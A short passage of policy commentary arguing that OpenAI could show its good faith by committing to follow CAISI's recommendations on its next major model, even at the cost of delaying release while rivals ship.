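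A company's future conduct will be most informative when its stated position works against its interests. OpenAI could create such a test by promising to follow CAISI's recommendations on its next major model, even if that meant delaying the release. Its rivals could release their models in the meantime, so OpenAI has little political or commercial reason to make that promise.
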